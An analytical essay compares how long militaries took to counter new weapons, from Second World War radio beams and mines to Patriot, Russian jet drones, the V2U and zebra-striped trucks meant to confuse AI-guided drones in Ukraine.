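The two-week rule fits JDAM fairly well, if "within weeks" means two or three, but it does not fit the other weapons. Excalibur took six weeks to fail even in Patt's own account, the air-dropped GBU-39 kept hitting for months, and Ukrainian officials recalled HIMARS working well for most of a year. The rule may be true in a weaker sense, because Patt was describing when countermeasures emerge, and the time to a first counter can be much shorter than the exploitation lag.

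For radios, three months is an update interval, and careful users may replace a radio before the enemy has defeated it. The figure therefore cannot show how long the enemy took to defeat the radios unless we know how many still worked when they were replaced. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe the opposite process near Pokrovsk in 2024. Russian drone operators arrived with a new frequency that Ukrainian countermeasures could not handle, and several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted. The account comes from a Ukrainian soldier who spoke to a newspaper, and it does not say how many days or weeks the adaptation took.

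Jamming still worked against many radio links later in the war. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a 2025 account by a man who had fought in Ukraine, in which 43 per cent of missions by small piloted attack drones ended in a hit and about 31 per cent failed because of jamming. These percentages come from one source and one period, so they cannot show how quickly a new radio loses its advantage.

Other people with experience of the war have suggested times much longer than two weeks. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post in 2024 that he expected weapons that were effective then to become much less so within a year. Lieutenant Colonel Taavi Liias of the Estonian forces says in ERR News' *Officer*, a 2026 report by the Estonian public broadcaster, that technology transforms the fighting about once a year. The speakers probably mean different events, from the first sign of a counter to a general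 change in how both sides fight, and none of them lists cases.

### Figures released for a purpose

Most of these figures became public because someone wanted to change a policy. Patt was urging Congress to let the Pentagon update software faster, and rapid declines supported his case. He also said that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50 per cent efficiency, while those that relied on companies struggled to reach 20 per cent. Those figures may well be accurate, but units with good programmers may also have had better pilots and equipment.

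The Ukrainian officials who spoke to The Washington Post hoped to draw attention to their need for better weapons. That gave them a reason to emphasise jamming and American bureaucracy rather than mistakes by their own gunners. A senior American defence official replied that the Pentagon and manufacturers sometimes supplied solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. The JDAM improvement in May 2023 is the only dated evidence for either side's account of how quickly fixes arrived.

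In Kyiv Post's *'Ukraine Effect' Stress-Testing US Defense Procurement*, Representative Rob Wittman makes a similar argument for faster American procurement. He says data from lost drones leads to new designs, often within days, and opponents adjust in weeks or months. The article doesn't identify any drone or give any dates, so his timings can't be used as separate evidence for Patt's.

Secrecy probably distorts the record further, because failures are easier to learn about than recoveries. A government that wants a replacement may let a reporter see a bad hit rate, but it has good reason to keep quiet once the replacement works. The record on both Excalibur and GLSDB ends at the point when fixes were due. Their declines may have been permanent, or the owners may have reversed them without telling anyone.

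### Russian strike drones

Russia began using the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies into its target, in late 2022. It then mass-produced its own version, the Geran. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that the Geran was significantly better at resisting jamming because its satellite-navigation receivers had several antenna elements. The improvement is plausible, but they rely on a single trade article from November 2024 and do not say how many drones reached their targets before and after the change, so its size is unknown.

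General interception rates do not measure how well jamming worked, because a drone that flies through jamming may still be shot down by a gun or a missile. The rates also changed little. The German foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives 84 per cent for August 2025 and 87 per cent for September. NATO's figure for May 2026 was 90 per cent, according to *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет*, published by the Ukrainian news site Racurs. If the new receivers helped more drones get through jamming, other defences had made up for it by May 2026.

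Russia did more damage mainly by launching more drones. The number of drones and missiles that Ukraine failed to intercept rose from 145 in February 2025 to 1,213 in October, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. In August 2025, drones delivered about 34 tons of explosive to their targets, compared with 13 tons by ballistic missiles and 6 by cruise missiles. Many more weapons can therefore get through even when the average interception rate is stable. The rate also varied with the size of the attack. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung found that Ukraine stopped 94 per cent of the drones in large attacks but often only 50 to 80 per cent in smaller ones.

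Jet engines had a clearer effect. Liias says the newest types fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour, about three times as fast as earlier drones and too fast for mobile teams with machine guns, except perhaps during the final dive. In October 2026, the Ukrainian General Staff reported that it had shot down nearly 60 per cent of Geran-4 jet drones over three months, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. About 40 per cent got through, compared with roughly 10 per cent of all drones in May.

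By late November, President Zelenskyy was putting the interception rate for jet drones at about 70 per cent. UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones, but there is a severe shortage* (2026) also reports figures for the night of 28 November that support his claim. Russia launched 162 drones, including 74 jets, and Ukraine had shot down 141 by morning, with the attack still under way. Even if the remaining 21 drones were all jets, Ukraine had stopped 53 of the 74, or 72 per cent. One night is little evidence of a trend, and both the 60 and 70 per cent figures come from a government at war.

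The jet drones gained their advantage by flying too fast for machine guns. Russia could do this without learning the rules that a Ukrainian weapon follows, so how quickly Ukraine catches up will depend on how fast it can build guns, interceptor drones and missiles for its fighter aircraft.

### Ballistic missiles and Patriot

Patriot is an American air-defence system and one of the few weapons Ukraine has that can stop a ballistic missile. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified its Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles to dive steeply or manoeuvre near the end of their flight. According to the newspaper's figures, repeated in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025), Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of ballistic missiles in August and only 6 per cent in September.

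The interception rate did fall, but September's figure of 6 per cent makes the fall look steeper than it was. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung counted 108 ballistic missiles in October, 240 per cent more than the month before, which implies about 32 missiles and two interceptions in September. With so few missiles, the underlying rate could easily have been as high as 20 per cent.

RUSI's 2025 analysis, *Iskander*, covers longer periods. Ukraine intercepted 67 of the 179 Iskander-M and similar North Korean missiles launched from June to September, or 37 per cent. Without September, when it intercepted an estimated two of 32, the rate was 44 per cent (65 of 147), which is within the foundation's estimate of 40 to 50 per cent. In the first 24 days of October, the rate was 18 per cent.

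However, from January to May 2025 Ukraine had intercepted only 20 of 128, or 16 per cent. The autumn rate was much worse than the summer's but about the same as the spring's. The drop from August to October looks like a Russian breakthrough, but given the spring rate it could also be a return to normal after three good months.

Averages are a poor guide here because Ukraine tended to stop either most of the missiles in an attack or none. In 36 of the 50 attacks between June and September, it intercepted nothing. Six engagements produced 52 of the 67 interceptions. One or two more or fewer of these successes could change a month's rate considerably, even if neither side had changed its equipment.

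The interception rate rose and fell again in 2026. It was 17 per cent in May by NATO's count and 40 per cent in June according to the Ukrainian defence ministry, as reported in Radio Svoboda's *Міноборони*. By August, more missiles were getting through, according to the headline of Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). From September to November, Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8 per cent. UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці* explains that independent researchers estimated the launches because the air force did not publish the total.

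| Period | Launched | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to August 2025 | About 147 | About 65 | 44% | Calculated from RUSI and the September row |
| September 2025 | About 32 | About 2 | 6% | Ukrainska Pravda, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |
| May 2026 | Not given | Not given | 17% | Racurs |
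| June 2026 | Not given | Not given | 40% | Radio Svoboda |
| September to November 2026 | About 331 | 26 | 8% | UNIAN |

The sources do not all count the same types of missile, so small differences between rows mean nothing.

The timing weakens the case that the new flight path caused the fall in September 2025. The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes a Ukrainian air force spokesman who said in May that Russia was improving its ballistic missiles, which made them harder to intercept. If the changed missiles were already in use by then, the best three months of the year came after Ukraine had recognised them. Russia may have refined the change over the summer or applied it to more missiles, but no public evidence shows when.

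RUSI considers a steeper flight path a plausible explanation for the fall in the interception rate. It also suggests better decoys, though it has no concrete evidence for them. It doubts that larger salvos explain the fall, because Ukraine seems to have done better against those. The missiles' ability to manoeuvre was not new, and *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, from the analyst newsletter Missile Matters, notes that the designers of Western interceptors had expected it. Changing the path requires only new software and mission planning, so Russia could have done it quickly and can do it again.

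Missile Matters also offers two explanations that require no change to the missile. One is that Russia may have aimed more often at places without a Patriot battery, since Ukraine had only six to eight. RUSI found that interception had become less effective over the years even around Kyiv and Odesa, which had Patriots, so this probably doesn't fully explain the decline.

The other explanation is that Ukraine had too few interceptors to fire more than one at each missile. If each interceptor has an independent 60 per cent chance of hitting, the chance that at least one hits is 84 per cent with two and 94 per cent with three. Firing one instead of two would therefore cut the rate from 84 to 60 per cent, even if the missile had not changed. Missile Matters concedes that the shortage already existed in August 2025, when the results were better.

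By autumn 2026 the shortage was much worse. The Pentagon was delaying about 60 interceptors, some of which European countries had already paid for, and UNIAN reports that Patriot launchers stood empty. An empty launcher cannot stop a missile on any path, so the 8 per cent figure for those months does not isolate the effect of the Russian changes. Separating the two causes would require knowing how many interceptors Ukraine fired at each missile, which Ukraine does not publish.

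## What the cases show when compared

The median time from a system's first combat use to an effective counter was about six months. Times ranged from zero to more than two years, and three systems still had no effective counter when the fighting or the record ended. How much new equipment an opponent had to build explains more of this variation than how the opponent learned the system's rule.

### Sixteen cases in order of lag

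The table marks the three censored cases. Styx and SA-6 come last because their lags include years of peace and are only upper limits. The last column rates the dates, not how well the counter worked.

| System | First combat use | Recognition | Effective exploitation | Lag, months | Main source of knowledge | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-Gerät beam | Early 1941 | Before use | At first heavy use | 0 | Anonymous letter, earlier beams | Low |
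| JDAM in Ukraine | February 2023 | Not public | Within weeks | Under 1 | Not public | Low |
| Knickebein beam | June to September 1940 | By June 1940 | August or September 1940 | 0 to 2 | Prisoners, documents, decrypts | Medium |
| Acoustic mine | October 1940 | October 1940 | By end of 1940 | Under 3 | Observation, then a specimen | Medium |
| ASV Mark II radar at night | June 1942 | Summer 1942 | Autumn 1942 | About 4 | Captured set, own research | Medium |
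| Excalibur shell in Ukraine | By December 2022 | Not public | March to August 2023 | 3 to 8, or longer | Not public | Low |
| Radio-controlled bombs | August 1943 | Before use | January to spring 1944 | 5 to 7 | Intercepted control signals | High |
| T-5 torpedo | September 1943 | Before use | January 1944 or later | 3.5 to 9, or longer | Own research, prisoners | Medium |
| Magnetic mine | September 1939 | September or October 1939 | March to June 1940 | 7 to 10 | Specimen | High |
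| ASV Mark III radar | February or March 1943 | September 1943 | February to April 1944 | 11 to 14 | Captured set | Medium |
| SA-2 over North Vietnam | July 1965 | Before use | January to October 1967 | 18 to 27 | Signals intelligence | Medium |
| GBU-39 bomb, air-dropped | November 2023 or later | Not public | None by April 2024 | Censored at 5 or less | None known | Low |
| X-Gerät beam | November 1940 | Before use | None clear by June 1941 | Censored at 7 | Decrypts, captured receiver | Low |
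| Pressure mine | June 1944 | June 1944 | None by May 1945 | Censored at almost 11 | Specimens | High |
| Styx missile against Israel | October 1967 | Before use | By October 1973 | Under 72 | Unclear | Low |
| SA-6 missile against Israel | October 1973 | By October 1973 | By June 1982 | Under 104 | Signals, reconnaissance | Low |

Some contests are left out of the comparison because they have no usable starting date. It is known when the RAF first dropped chaff, for example, but not when the German radars it confused first guided a fighter. The Ground-Launched Small Diameter Bomb (GLSDB) is left out because it had no initial period of success, and changes to Russia's ballistic missiles are left out because the shortage of Patriot interceptors hides their effect.

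The median lag is about six months for the fourteen systems left after excluding Styx and SA-6. This figure uses the midpoint of each range and ranks the three censored systems above the rest. Using the shortest lag in each range gives four and a half months, and using the longest gives eight and a half. If Jones was right that jamming beat X-Gerät within eleven weeks, the median drops by less than two weeks.

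The mean lag is much less stable. It is about six months for the eleven systems with a measured lag, but rises to nineteen months if Styx and SA-6 are included at their upper limits. Nobody knows how long either of those two counters took.

### Moving the start or the end of the clock

| Interval measured | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combat use to first counter | 0 | 1 to 2 months | 7 to 8 months |
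| First combat use to effective exploitation | 0 | About 6 months | 18 to 27 months |
| Fielding to effective exploitation | Unknown | At least 10 months | Over 9 years |

Measuring the lag only to the first counter cuts the median by at least two-thirds. The lag for the T-5 shrinks to 17 days, the time it took for one escort group to get noisemakers. The pressure mine, which nobody defeated, now counts as countered within two weeks, because the Allies ordered ships to slow down.

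Measuring from fielding lengthens the lag, mostly for weapons designed in peacetime. The lag for the SA-2 grows from about two years to more than nine, and the American weapons in Ukraine had also been in service for years before Ukraine received them. Fielding dates for several wartime systems are missing, so ten months is a minimum.

### What set the pace

Capturing a specimen of a weapon did not guarantee a quick counter. After each mine's first use, Britain took seventy fewer days to recover a pressure mine than a magnetic mine, but of the two it swept only the magnetic mine. A specimen was also not always necessary, since American ships first jammed the radio-controlled bombs using signals they had recorded themselves.

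The two British radars that Germany recovered from crashed bombers are a better test, because Germany learned about both in the same way. The German navy took about a year to get a useful receiver for the first radar and four months for the second. This time it did not wait for proof of the threat, and it could adapt a receiver it already had.

The T-5 torpedo and the radio-controlled bombs show how much time early preparation saved. Germany introduced them within a month of each other, and the Allies had warning of both. The noisemaker was in production before the torpedo's first large attack, whereas work on a jammer that covered the bombs' actual frequency began only after the bomb attacks did. Escorts used the noisemaker after 17 days and the first working jammer after 91. But the noisemaker reached wide use only about one and a half to three and a half months faster than the jammer.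 If the noisemaker took effect only when the torpedo's results visibly declined, preparation saved no time. Preparation shortened the design work, but dockyards still had to equip the ships.

The clearest difference is that counters needing only a new setting came faster than those needing new hardware. After the landing at Woodbridge, longer chaff probably took the RAF weeks, while the new Serrate took about six months. The US Air Force took about 18 months to get satisfactory jamming pods into wide use over North Vietnam, but it could retune them at once. British sweepers likewise set off mines of reversed polarity by reversing the current in their cables.

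Interrogating prisoners and probing enemy systems contributed less. Prisoners correctly told the Allies that the T-5 was meant for use against escorts, but were wrong about where its hydrophones were. The RAF's bait flight in 1942 probably made Serrate possible, and American drones recorded missile signals in 1966, but neither determined when an effective counter entered service.

### Understanding or production

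For seven systems, the time needed to understand the rule can be separated from the time needed to put a counter into effective use.

| System | Time to understand | Further time to effective exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine | 82 days | 4 to 7 months |
| Acoustic mine | 2 to 4 weeks | About 2 months |
| Pressure mine | About 2 weeks | No effective sweep |
| Radio-controlled bombs | 71 days to find the signal | 2.5 to 5 months |
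| T-5 torpedo | Largely before use | 3.5 months or longer |
| SA-2 missile | Largely before use | 18 to 27 months |
| ASV Mark III radar | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 7 months |

Production and fitting took longer than working out the rule in every case except the ASV Mark III, where the German navy spent half the time looking for the wrong cause. X-Gerät is a second exception, though it does not fit the table. The British had a jammer in place, but a wrong measurement made it useless. Engineers often began building before they fully understood the rule, so the two stages cannot be cleanly separated in some cases.

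The need for new hardware therefore ranks first among the causes of delay. Misdiagnosis ranks second, because it could delay a counter as long as manufacturing did. Lack of earlier preparation ranks third. The source of the knowledge, whether a specimen, an intercepted signal or a prisoner, mattered least, provided that the knowledge was correct and reached the people designing the counter. This ranking rests on a handful of pairs of cases, and the cases in each pair differ in more than one respect.

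It also assumes that the opponent wanted to use the counter as soon as it was ready. The RAF waited fifteen months to use chaff after approving it, largely because British radar was also vulnerable to it. When both sides have the same weakness, fear of retaliation can delay a counter longer than any technical problem.

### How owners protected their logic

Withholding a system keeps an opponent from studying it before a war but does not slow him down once fighting starts. The owner also gives up whatever the weapon would have achieved in the meantime. Germany held back its pressure mine until June 1944, but the Allies had two specimens eleven days after its first use.

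A wartime reserve mode is a less drastic form of withholding. The owner fields the system and trains with it, but keeps one frequency, pulse pattern or setting switched off until war. An opponent who has recorded the radar for years then meets a signal that is not in his files. However, crews get little practice with the reserved mode, its faults may appear only in combat, and the surprise works only once. Kampfgruppe 100 did something similar within a single night when it switched on decoy beams early and the real ones only minutes before the bombers arrived.

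Variation between units makes an opponent work harder even after he understands the rule. A minefield with both polarities and different ship counts took many more sweeping passes to clear than a uniform one. But units that differ in one respect may still share a weakness. German radio-controlled bombs could use many control frequencies, but British engineers designed a jammer against the one intermediate frequency that all the bombs' receivers used.

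Owners can also change the logic after it fails, and software has made some of these changes much quicker. Many search receivers and jammers identify a radar by comparing its signal with a stored list called a threat library. When a radar changes, analysts record the new signal, programmers revise the list and choose a response, and units load the new version. The USAF Test Pilot School manual covers this work in a separate section as Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming. A new library lets the equipment identify any signal it can receive, but cannot extend an aerial's frequency range or make a receiver more sensitive.

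### The American jammers of the 1980s

In the 1980s, the US Air Force tried to avoid the lag by designing jammers against radars the Soviet Union had not yet built. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Electronic Countermeasures Went Wrong* (1989) traces the policy to a 1981 directive from Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. He observed that the services started behind because they designed jammers only against equipment already deployed or well along in development. He told them to plan for the threat that intelligence analysts projected.

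About fifty executives from electronics companies joined officials on a committee to forecast Soviet technology. Planners in the Pentagon and industry assumed that Soviet radars would switch from analogue to digital signal processing, as American ones had, and would then be vulnerable to the same kinds of jamming. The Soviet Union continued to use mainly analogue processors, which resisted the new American techniques. American companies had largely stopped developing analogue equipment, so they could not build realistic copies of the Soviet radars to test their jammers against.

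Brigadier General Noah Loy, who ran the Air Force's electronic combat purchases, gave this account of the mistake. John Krieck, a company president who had served on the committee, remembered its forecasts as fairly accurate. The committee's reports were still secret, so readers could not check either claim.

The hardware also aged during development. The jamming system for the B-1B bomber was designed against the Soviet threat as analysts had described it in 1974. When the government revived the bomber in 1981, engineers added a new computer and new techniques to a receiver that nobody had fully developed or tested. Loy said that software could not correct the receiver's limits. Another jammer, intended for both Air Force and Navy fighters, began with a request for designs in 1978 and was still about two years from wide service in 1989, for a total development time of roughly thirteen years.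 Warsaw Pact forces fielded ten new surface-to-air missile systems in the 1980s alone.

DeLauer was right that jammers lagged behind the radars they had to defeat, but his remedy required designers to guess about radars they did not yet know. McCue makes a related criticism of weapon design that starts from a complete list of requirements. A jammer has to defeat whatever the enemy does next, so its requirements change each time someone imagines a new countermeasure, and designers may never finish. By 1989 the Air Force was asking for simpler systems and relying more on stealth, which avoids detection instead of defeating each radar. Nobody had tested the unfinished jammers in a war, so the episode is evidence that development was slow and costly, but it does not show how many aircraft the jammers would have saved.

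### Luttwak on success and reaction

The strategist Edward Luttwak (2002), in *Strategy*, a talk on his book of the same name, argues that military advantages fade because victory makes enemies react and neutrals take sides against the winner. Repeating a winning formula in war therefore leads, he says, to a "culminating point of success" and then to collapse, whereas a business with a good product can usually sell more of it by doing the same thing on a larger scale.

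He applies this to weapons as well as to empires. If someone invented an antitank weapon that no countermeasure could defeat, armies would stop using tanks, and the weapon would have nothing left to destroy. Even an unbeatable rule can therefore lose its value through avoidance, which a simple account of measure and countermeasure leaves out. The pressure mine comes close to being an example, because the Allies could not sweep it and slowed their ships instead.

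Luttwak's argument predicts the direction of change but not its speed. If greater success brought a faster reaction, the most damaging systems should have had the shortest lags, but the cases do not clearly show this. The 10-centimetre radar kept its advantage for about a year, even though sightings with it peaked in May 1943, while the British countered Y-Gerät before it could do much harm. Luttwak also writes, in a passage of his book quoted in Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy*, that a course of action tends to turn into its opposite unless some outside change outweighs this logic. That exception makes almost any lag compatible with his theory.

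Fear of retaliation, a matter of policy, helped decide when each side first used chaff. The chaff case is therefore relevant to a question raised in a monograph from the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute about where policy fits if war has a logic of its own.

Luttwak does give practical advice that agrees with the record on variation. In another passage quoted by Warbird Forum, he advises governments to develop "diverse second-best equipment" alongside the best design, although engineers will see this as waste. An opponent who learns to defeat the best design must then still defeat the other equipment.

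A weapon can be worth building even if someone will eventually counter it. McCue calls the opposite conclusion the fallacy of the second-to-last move. Six months of advantage may be enough to win a campaign, and a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one. He also warns against judging a system as though the opponent could not react. Critics dismissed a balloon-borne radar on the Mexican border because it caught no aircraft carrying drugs. Smugglers had moved to trucks and freight containers, possibly because of the radar, and may have been worse off for the change.

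### A learning curve for fatal attacks

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, put numbers on a contest between two adapting sides. They studied deaths among coalition troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. A fatal day was one on which hostile action killed at least one soldier in a province. They measured the intervals between fatal days and fitted this formula:

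nth interval = first interval × n^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly the intervals shrink. The following table shows the results, in days, for a first interval of 100 days.

| Interval | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4th | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 25th | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 100th | 100 | 10 | 1 |

With b at 0.5, the first 25 intervals add up to about 864 days, compared with 2,500 if the insurgents had not become more effective. The fitted values of b were widely scattered around 0.5.

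Johnson and colleagues explain that value by supposing that a coin toss after each fatal day moves the insurgents' lead over the military up or down by one step. Because the steps are independent, their variances add up, so the typical size of the lead grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the rate of fatal days is proportional to the lead, the intervals between fatal days shrink as n^(−0.5). The exponent b is close to 0 when the military matches every insurgent advance and 1 when it never responds.

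They also found that provinces with a longer first interval had a larger b:

b = 0.91 × log₁₀(first interval in days) − 1.25

A first interval of 100 days gives a b of 0.57. When this relation was used to predict later fatal days from the first interval alone, even the worst prediction had the right order of magnitude. But a first interval of 10 days gives a b of −0.34, which would mean that attacks became rarer, while the theory predicts values of zero or more. Part of the relation may also be a product of the fitting. Random scatter that makes a fitted line steeper usually raises its starting point too, so a large b and a long first interval tend to appear together.

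A revised version of *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) explains the same curve without an arms race. It argues that an insurgent group's size determines how often it attacks, because more fighters carry out more attacks. If so, recruitment could shorten the intervals between attacks even if nobody learned anything about the enemy.

Whichever explanation is right, b does not measure an exploitation lag. The formula includes neither the date when one side understood a particular rule nor the date when a counter came into wide use. It counts fatal days rather than months, and it combines all kinds of attack, from bombs to ambushes, unless the analyst separates them. The closest these data come to showing effective exploitation is in Iraq, where the intervals began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. But that change could reflect more troops,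 new tactics or local politics as easily as a technical counter.

### How much weight the median can bear

Selection bias affects both the learning curve and the sixteen cases. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve, so the typical b describes places where the insurgents were doing well. Similarly, military historians usually record a fixed rule because someone defeated it. If the table has missed five systems that nobody defeated, the median for all nineteen would be about a year instead of six months.

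The fourteen cases are a small sample and were not chosen at random. With the censored systems again ranked last, a standard calculation puts the median between about three months and nearly two years, with roughly 94 per cent confidence. That range allows only for chance, not for wrong dates or missing cases.

The cases are also linked. Ten of the fourteen come from the war between Germany and the Allies, and eight of those are German systems that Britain and its allies countered. The British dealt with the acoustic mine more quickly because they had already organised to sweep magnetic ones, and they recognised Y-Gerät partly because they had studied the earlier beams. Grouping the fourteen systems into seven contests, with one typical lag for each, still gives a median of about six months, but from only seven observations, five of them from the same war.

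## What the record suggests for autonomous systems

Nobody has yet published the figures needed to calculate an exploitation lag for drones that find or follow their targets with trained software. Specialists on both sides of the war in Ukraine have examined such drones, and troops have tried several counters, but there are no success rates from before and after any of them. Any estimate has to be based on analogy with older weapons, whose median lag was about six months. By that analogy, counters that need only paint or a change of habits could come sooner, while those that need new equipment would probably still take months.

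Such a drone follows a learned policy rather than rules written by a programmer. Training on many examples adjusts the numbers in a neural network until the network responds as its designers want. Those numbers normally don't change during a flight, so the drone's behaviour is still fixed logic in the sense used here.

### Machine-vision drones in Ukraine

Machine vision lets a drone recognise a target in its camera image and keep steering towards it after jamming has cut the operator's radio link. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) dates both sides' growing interest in it to mid-2023. Russia first used it later that year in the Lancet-3, a drone that circles until its operator finds something to attack.

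The early versions often failed even without enemy interference. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". He said that small piloted drones had trouble following moving targets and that their cameras could not recognise one at 500 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives a much better average distance of 1 kilometre in combat. The two figures may describe different aircraft, but there is still no agreed baseline for measuring a decline.

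Ukrainian gunners protected themselves from the Lancet mainly by changing their habits. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe crews who put nets around their guns, left them after firing, and moved them between one shelter for hiding and another for shooting. These measures would work just as well against a drone with a human pilot, so they do not show that anyone had learned how the Lancet recognised targets.

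Recorded Lancet strikes rose from 898 in 2022 and 2023 combined to just over 1,800 in 2024, but this doesn't show whether the counters worked. Russian crews launched Lancets one after another until one hit, so they could have kept destroying guns even if each drone had become less likely to hit.

### The V2U

The Russian V2U is the best-documented drone that may choose its own targets. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Ukrainian military intelligence traced it to a public display in Kazan in September 2024. Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had inspected recovered examples. Military intelligence published its analysis on 9 June, three to four months after that first known use.

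The analysis listed the drone's parts and suggested how it worked. The drone had an Nvidia computer, a camera, and a 128-gigabyte drive that could hold pictures of the ground for navigation. It also had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which could let an operator take control. None of this showed what the drone would mistake for a target or which targets it would miss.

Watching the drones did not reveal their targeting rule either. In May 2025, seven V2Us attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. Long War Journal points out that the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack both.

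Ukraine learned more from later captures. By August 2025 investigators had found the names of other versions in the drone's software, according to Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025). In September 2026 Beskrestnov said that data from Russian drones included names for the objects their networks could recognise, such as tank, vehicle, railway and locomotive. Ukraina.ru's *Российские дроны с ИИ стали новым кошмаром для Киева* (2026), a Russian report of his remarks, adds that the network was an old version of YOLO, a widely available object-recognition program.

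A list of labels shows which objects the drone is meant to detect, but not which changes to a tank's appearance would prevent detection. Beskrestnov also inferred that the networks were growing, because the V2U's storage had increased from 128 gigabytes to between 2 and 4 terabytes. The extra space more likely holds pictures of the ground or recorded video, since a YOLO network usually takes up less than one gigabyte.

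Russia changed the V2U drone at least once within seven months of its first combat use. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov in September 2025, just after he examined a third V2U without a modem. These drones had no radio link for Ukrainian jammers to cut. Telegraf calls interceptor drones the only effective counter.

Interceptors can bring down the V2U without deceiving its software. *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence*, a Censor.NET report, gives its speed as 60 to 100 kilometres an hour, slow enough for a small drone to catch. Beskrestnov had said by June 2025 that Russia was training the V2U to dodge interceptors, but Telegraf still described interceptors as effective in January 2026. No source gives the share of V2Us that reached a target at either date.

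### Other captured drones

Finding a computer in a downed drone does not prove that the computer was choosing targets. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that on 24 June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described an Nvidia computer in a downed Geran-2. More than a year later, Beskrestnov was still saying that Gerans would eventually recognise targets.

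The evidence of autonomous target selection is stronger for a newer version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone. One hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen the target itself.

Two weeks after that strike, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that every drone still needed at least one human operator. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an operator, since someone still has to prepare and launch a V2U. Whether a person approves each attack matters for the lag because that person can notice a trick the software misses.

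Jamming can also give the defender a drone to study. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone with automatic final guidance that Ukrainian jamming brought down in the Kherson region. The drone was still vulnerable to jamming because it had not yet locked on to a target, and the Ukrainians recovered it to take apart.

### Stripes against the Hornet

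The paint on Russian trucks is the closest thing to a counter aimed at learned behaviour. The Hornet is an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against supply vehicles far behind the front. It can detect and track targets with trained software and uses the Starlink satellite network to resist jamming. Ukraine began using it on a large scale early in 2026, according to Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели – были в шоке* (2026), a Russian report.

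Russian bloggers began to report trucks with black and white stripes in late May, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026). That was almost five months after large-scale use began, even though paint is one of the simplest possible counters. Russia may have needed time to identify the threat, or the attacks may have grown slowly. Ukrainian strikes at this range increased fourfold between February and May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which relays a report in The Telegraph.

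Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint could work because striped vehicles no longer resemble the pictures used to train the drone's software (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, 2026). But he expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life". The drone's owner could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern.

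Both sides seem to have begun this cycle. RFE/RL reported a Russian truck with a swirling pattern instead of stripes, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, said Ukraine was continuously adapting to the camouflage. He refused to give details, so it is not known whether Ukraine retrained any software or how long that took.

The stripes painted on Russian trucks make them more conspicuous to a person watching a drone's video. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* suggests that the stripes are probably meant to defeat the drone's automatic search, before an operator sees the truck. TWZ adds that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) says the effect also depends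 on whether the drone has a thermal camera and whether the paint reduces the vehicle's heat signature.

Ukrainian officials have claimed more than the evidence supports. On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said that the stripes would not make Ukrainian strikes less effective, according to UNITED24 Media. The paint was then only days old, and he had good reason to discourage the Russians from using it. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its drone software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no test results.

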